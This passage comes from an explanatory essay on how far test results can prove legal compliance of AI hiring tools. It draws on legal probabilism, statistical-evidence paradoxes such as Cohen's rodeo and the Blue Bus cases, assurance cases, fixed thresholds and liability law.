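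Whether 88% is enough depends on the cost of mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a formula for this in court cases. Applied to a regulator's decision, it tells the regulator to accept the tool if

P(compliant) / P(non-compliant) > cost of accepting a bad tool / cost of rejecting a good one

If accepting a bad tool is as harmful as rejecting a good one, any probability of compliance above 50% is enough, which matches the usual civil standard. If accepting a bad tool is nine times as harmful, the regulator needs 90%, and the passing test result falls slightly short. The formula leaves out the option of asking for more evidence, which is often sensible when the result is close.

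The harder problem for AI benchmarks is that hardly anyone knows their error rates. To measure how often a test passes non-compliant systems, testers need systems that they already know, from other evidence, to be non-compliant. They could build hiring models with deliberate faults. If none of 25 independently built faulty models passed, the 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate would be about 11%, just low enough for the example. But planted faults may be easier to detect than accidental ones.

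A clean result is especially weak evidence about rare harms. If the alternative to a harmless system is one that causes harm in 0.3% of cases, 1,000 clean tests multiply the odds that the system is harmless by about 20. If the alternative causes harm once in 100,000 cases, the same tests multiply the odds by only 1.01, which raises a 70% belief that the system is harmless to 70.2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of limit a ceiling and points out that a laboratory can calculate it before testing. Below a certain harm rate, the paper recommends relying on other evidence instead of certifying by benchmark. Above that rate, a benchmark of practical size can be quite informative, so the paper also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless.

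A compliance claim usually requires several things to be true at once, which lowers its probability further. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49. A court can therefore accept each part of a case as more likely than not even though the whole case is less likely than not, which philosophers call the conjunction paradox. The argument from a legal duty to a conclusion about a hiring tool took five steps. If the steps are independent and each is 90% likely to be sound, the whole argument is 59% likely to be sound. For the whole argument to reach 95%, each step would need to reach about 99%.

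### When a high probability is not enough

Many philosophers think even a high probability can be the wrong kind of evidence for a verdict. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about any particular spectator. The probability that a given spectator didn't pay is 0.501, which seems to meet the civil standard. But if it did, the organisers could sue everyone and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 spectators had already paid.

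Cohen concludes that the standard of proof can't be an ordinary probability. If it were, the two sides would be dividing a fixed amount of merit, and a defendant could lose despite having 0.499 of it. Cohen thinks courts should instead compare the strengths of the cases the two sides put forward, and these strengths need not add up to one.

Courts have taken a similar view. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver off the road in Massachusetts. Only one company ran a bus line on that street, but the court held that "mathematical chances" pointing to that company weren't enough to make it liable.

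One explanation is that such statistics have no causal connection to the event. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gives the example of a taxi that causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six out of ten taxis. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson sees individualised evidence as a kind of guarantee against a verdict that is right only by luck.

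Thomson accepts some statistics as individualised evidence. If a company's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, that difference can count as such evidence for a rejected Black applicant's claim, because an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, propose a different test, called sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court probably wouldn't have made it if it had been false. Suppose the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in a town, and a witness who is right 70% of the time identifies a Blue Bus. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have said so, but the company's market share would have been the same.

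But they don't think courts should sacrifice accuracy for sensitivity. They ask which legal system readers would choose for their children, one whose courts convict only when they know someone is guilty or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second themselves. They distrust bare statistics because of their effect on incentives. If the rodeo's organisers can win against everybody, the threat of a lawsuit gives nobody a reason to pay.

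Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a court often can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive. A witness with a secret grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whatever happened, yet a court that doesn't know this can properly rely on the testimony. Smith suggests asking whether a mistake would need an explanation. If the witness is wrong, something such as a lie or a hallucination must explain it, whereas no explanation is needed if the bus happens to be one of the few that Blue Bus doesn't own. Smith says that only the testimony gives the claim "normic support".

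Defenders of probability rightly point out that eyewitnesses are often unreliable, so refusing strong statistics in favour of weaker testimony can produce more wrong verdicts. Hedden and Colyvan (2019) argue in *Legal Probabilism* that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Others accept that view but add conditions, such as allowing a court to lower its estimate when one side fails to produce evidence it should have had.

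Ross points out that courts already rely on statistics when they accept a DNA match. A person who learns that a new neighbour is almost certainly a murderer can avoid him without deciding whether he is guilty, but a court has to decide. Ross might acquit a prisoner if the only evidence were that 99 of the 100 people in the yard attacked a guard, but he thinks a court can reasonably convict on a DNA match with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. In another paper, he defends liability even in the Blue Bus case, a position he calls "heretical" among philosophers.

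### Rates and individual cases

The problem hardly arises when the legal claim is about a rate. If a tool selects women much less often than men, the tool's behaviour causes that pattern in the sample, as Thomson requires. A tool with equal selection rates would probably have produced a different sample, so the finding is also sensitive. Smith's condition seems harder to meet, because an unlucky random sample needs no special explanation. But courts have a good reason not to apply that condition to rates, because a random sample could then never prove one.

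Claims about one person's treatment are much harder to prove than claims about an overall gap. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. With equal treatment, it would have selected about 40 of the women. If the bias helped no woman, about 10 of the 70 rejected women were rejected because of it. The probability that bias caused any one woman's rejection is therefore about 14%, even if a larger sample proves the overall gap beyond reasonable doubt.

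Cohen's puzzle arises again if the gap is very large. Suppose the tool selects 60 of the 100 men and 10 of the 100 women. At the men's rate, it would have selected about 50 of the 90 rejected women, or 56%. Each of the 90 could then meet the civil standard, although about 40 of them would have been rejected even at the men's rate.

US law partly avoids the problem by shifting the burden of proof. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a pattern of intentional discrimination, the employer must show it had lawful reasons for rejecting individual applicants. The employer can more easily prove this because it has the records.

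With a machine learning system, an expert can often produce the individual evidence that was missing in the rodeo case. If the provider has kept the version of the tool that rejected a woman, the expert can change the details that reveal her sex and rerun her application. If the tool then shortlists her, that is causal evidence about her own case. Someone still has to decide which details to change. Her first name is an obvious choice, but it is less clear whether to change a career break or membership of a women's football club.

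The same distinction applies to personal data. If a developer used 90% of the CVs on a website, that is only bare statistical evidence that it used Anna's. A membership inference attack measures how the model responds to Anna's own CV, and training on that CV would help explain the response.

### Which legal claims tests can prove

| Claim | Example | Highest standard tests alone can reach | What must be added |
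|---|---|---|---|
| A rate in a defined population | The tool selects women at no less than 80% of men's rate | Beyond reasonable doubt, for the version and population tested | Proof that employers use that version on similar applicants |
| "Never" or "for any person" | Nobody can extract any applicant's CV | None, unless testers can try every possible case | Design evidence or a mathematical proof |
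| A reason or justification | The tool rejected her for a job-related reason | Often the balance of probabilities or higher on which inputs changed the result, but none on whether the reason is lawful | Decision records, a validation study and legal judgement |
| A process | The provider set its threshold before testing | None | Dated records, interviews and inspections |

A large random sample can make chance an extremely unlikely explanation for a gap in selection rates, so tests can prove such a gap even to the criminal standard. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) similarly considers behavioural tests often adequate for demographic bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on what a model can do, but not for claims about a model's internal workings or its behaviour over long tasks. The claim about bias is right if the word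 means a difference in rates, but it overstates what tests can prove if the word means unlawful discrimination, because a court may still have to decide whether the difference is justified.

Claims about every person are much harder to prove with tests. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 CVs and tries to extract 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If exactly one of the 100,000 can be extracted, the test will miss it 99% of the time. Testing all 100,000 would show whether the attacks the developer used can extract any CV, but not whether other attacks could. The EDPB's standard of an "insignificant" likelihood raises the same problem, because it has to hold for each person.

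Tests can prove a claim about every possible input to a very simple system. If a model's output depends only on the answers to five yes/no questions, a tester can try all 32 combinations. A model that reads free text has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Tests work well for showing what led a system to its decision, since an expert can rerun an application with different inputs to see which ones change the result. But if a loan officer made the final decision, the test may not reveal the officer's reason. Showing that a reason is lawful requires different evidence. For example, a correlation between scores and job performance may support a claim that a hiring criterion is job related, but a judge has to decide whether that justifies the disadvantage the criterion causes women.

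A test score is almost no evidence of whether a company followed a required process, unless the duty is only to run the test. Test results can still contradict a company's records, as when a chatbot prints health data that its developer claims never to have collected.

### Thresholds, assurance cases and liability

Legislators could make passing a test sufficient proof of compliance by writing the test into the law. If a statute required a hiring tool to have a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 on a specified sample, a tool that passed would comply by definition. Speed limits work this way, so nobody has to prove in each case that driving above 60 km/h was dangerous. A provider would know before sale whether its tool was lawful, competitors would face the same rule, and software could repeat the test after every update.

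*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* supports this case for automation. It argues that the evidence auditors receive is often six months old, and reports that automated tools have cut compliance costs in finance by 40% to 70%. For a system that changes every week, a slightly crude test that runs on every new version may well be more useful than a thorough report on an old one.

The main difficulty with a fixed threshold is choosing the number. Legislators would have to justify 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9. Developers would also design their systems to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. A fixed threshold seems best suited to outcomes that regulators can measure and check independently. It would be a poor way to decide whether a recruiter has a real opportunity to overrule a hiring tool.

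An assurance case uses test results as evidence in a larger argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to a requirement such as safety. The evidence supports narrow claims, which in turn support a general one. Engineers use assurance cases in aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator also structures explanations of AI systems as claims, arguments and evidence.

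For a hiring tool, the general claim might be that the tool doesn't unlawfully disadvantage women at a particular employer. The provider could support it with four narrower claims:

- The tool selects women and men at similar rates, according to an audit.
- The employer uses the tested version and cutoff, according to system logs.
- No input acts as a proxy for sex without being job related, according to design documents and a validation study.
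- The employer would notice if the rates changed, according to its monitoring plan and past reports.

An assessor who doubts the overall claim can then see which part is weak. If the validation study covered office jobs and the employer is hiring warehouse staff, a good audit doesn't fill that gap. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests also calculating a ceiling on the confidence each piece of evidence can support. An assurance case that expressed more confidence than its evidence allowed could then be shown to be unsound. The paper does this only for clean benchmark results and leaves interpretability findings and expert judgement to future work.

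Assurance cases can also become exercises in persuasion, because the company seeking approval usually writes them. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, but the official review found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. An independent assessor with time to look for contrary evidence is therefore at least as important as the structure of the case.

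Other approaches don't require proof of compliance in advance. A regulator can require a process, such as yearly testing and prompt correction of faults, and check whether the company followed it. Courts can then deal with any harm that occurs. The argument for this is strong because a court can examine a real decision about a real person instead of predicting how a system will behave. Companies that may have to pay damages also have a reason to look for faults that regulators didn't think to test for.

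Liability works poorly when victims don't know they have been harmed. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits also deter too little when harm is spread across many people or the responsible party can't pay for it. With hiring tools, victims are often unaware and the harm is often spread out, since a rejected applicant rarely learns what the tool did and each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Damages also can't undo some harms, such as the loss of privacy when medical records leak.

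Lawmakers can help claimants by easing the burden of proof. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. A missing test file, or one that shows a breach of those rules, could therefore help an injured person win. But the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant must therefore still rely on discrimination law.
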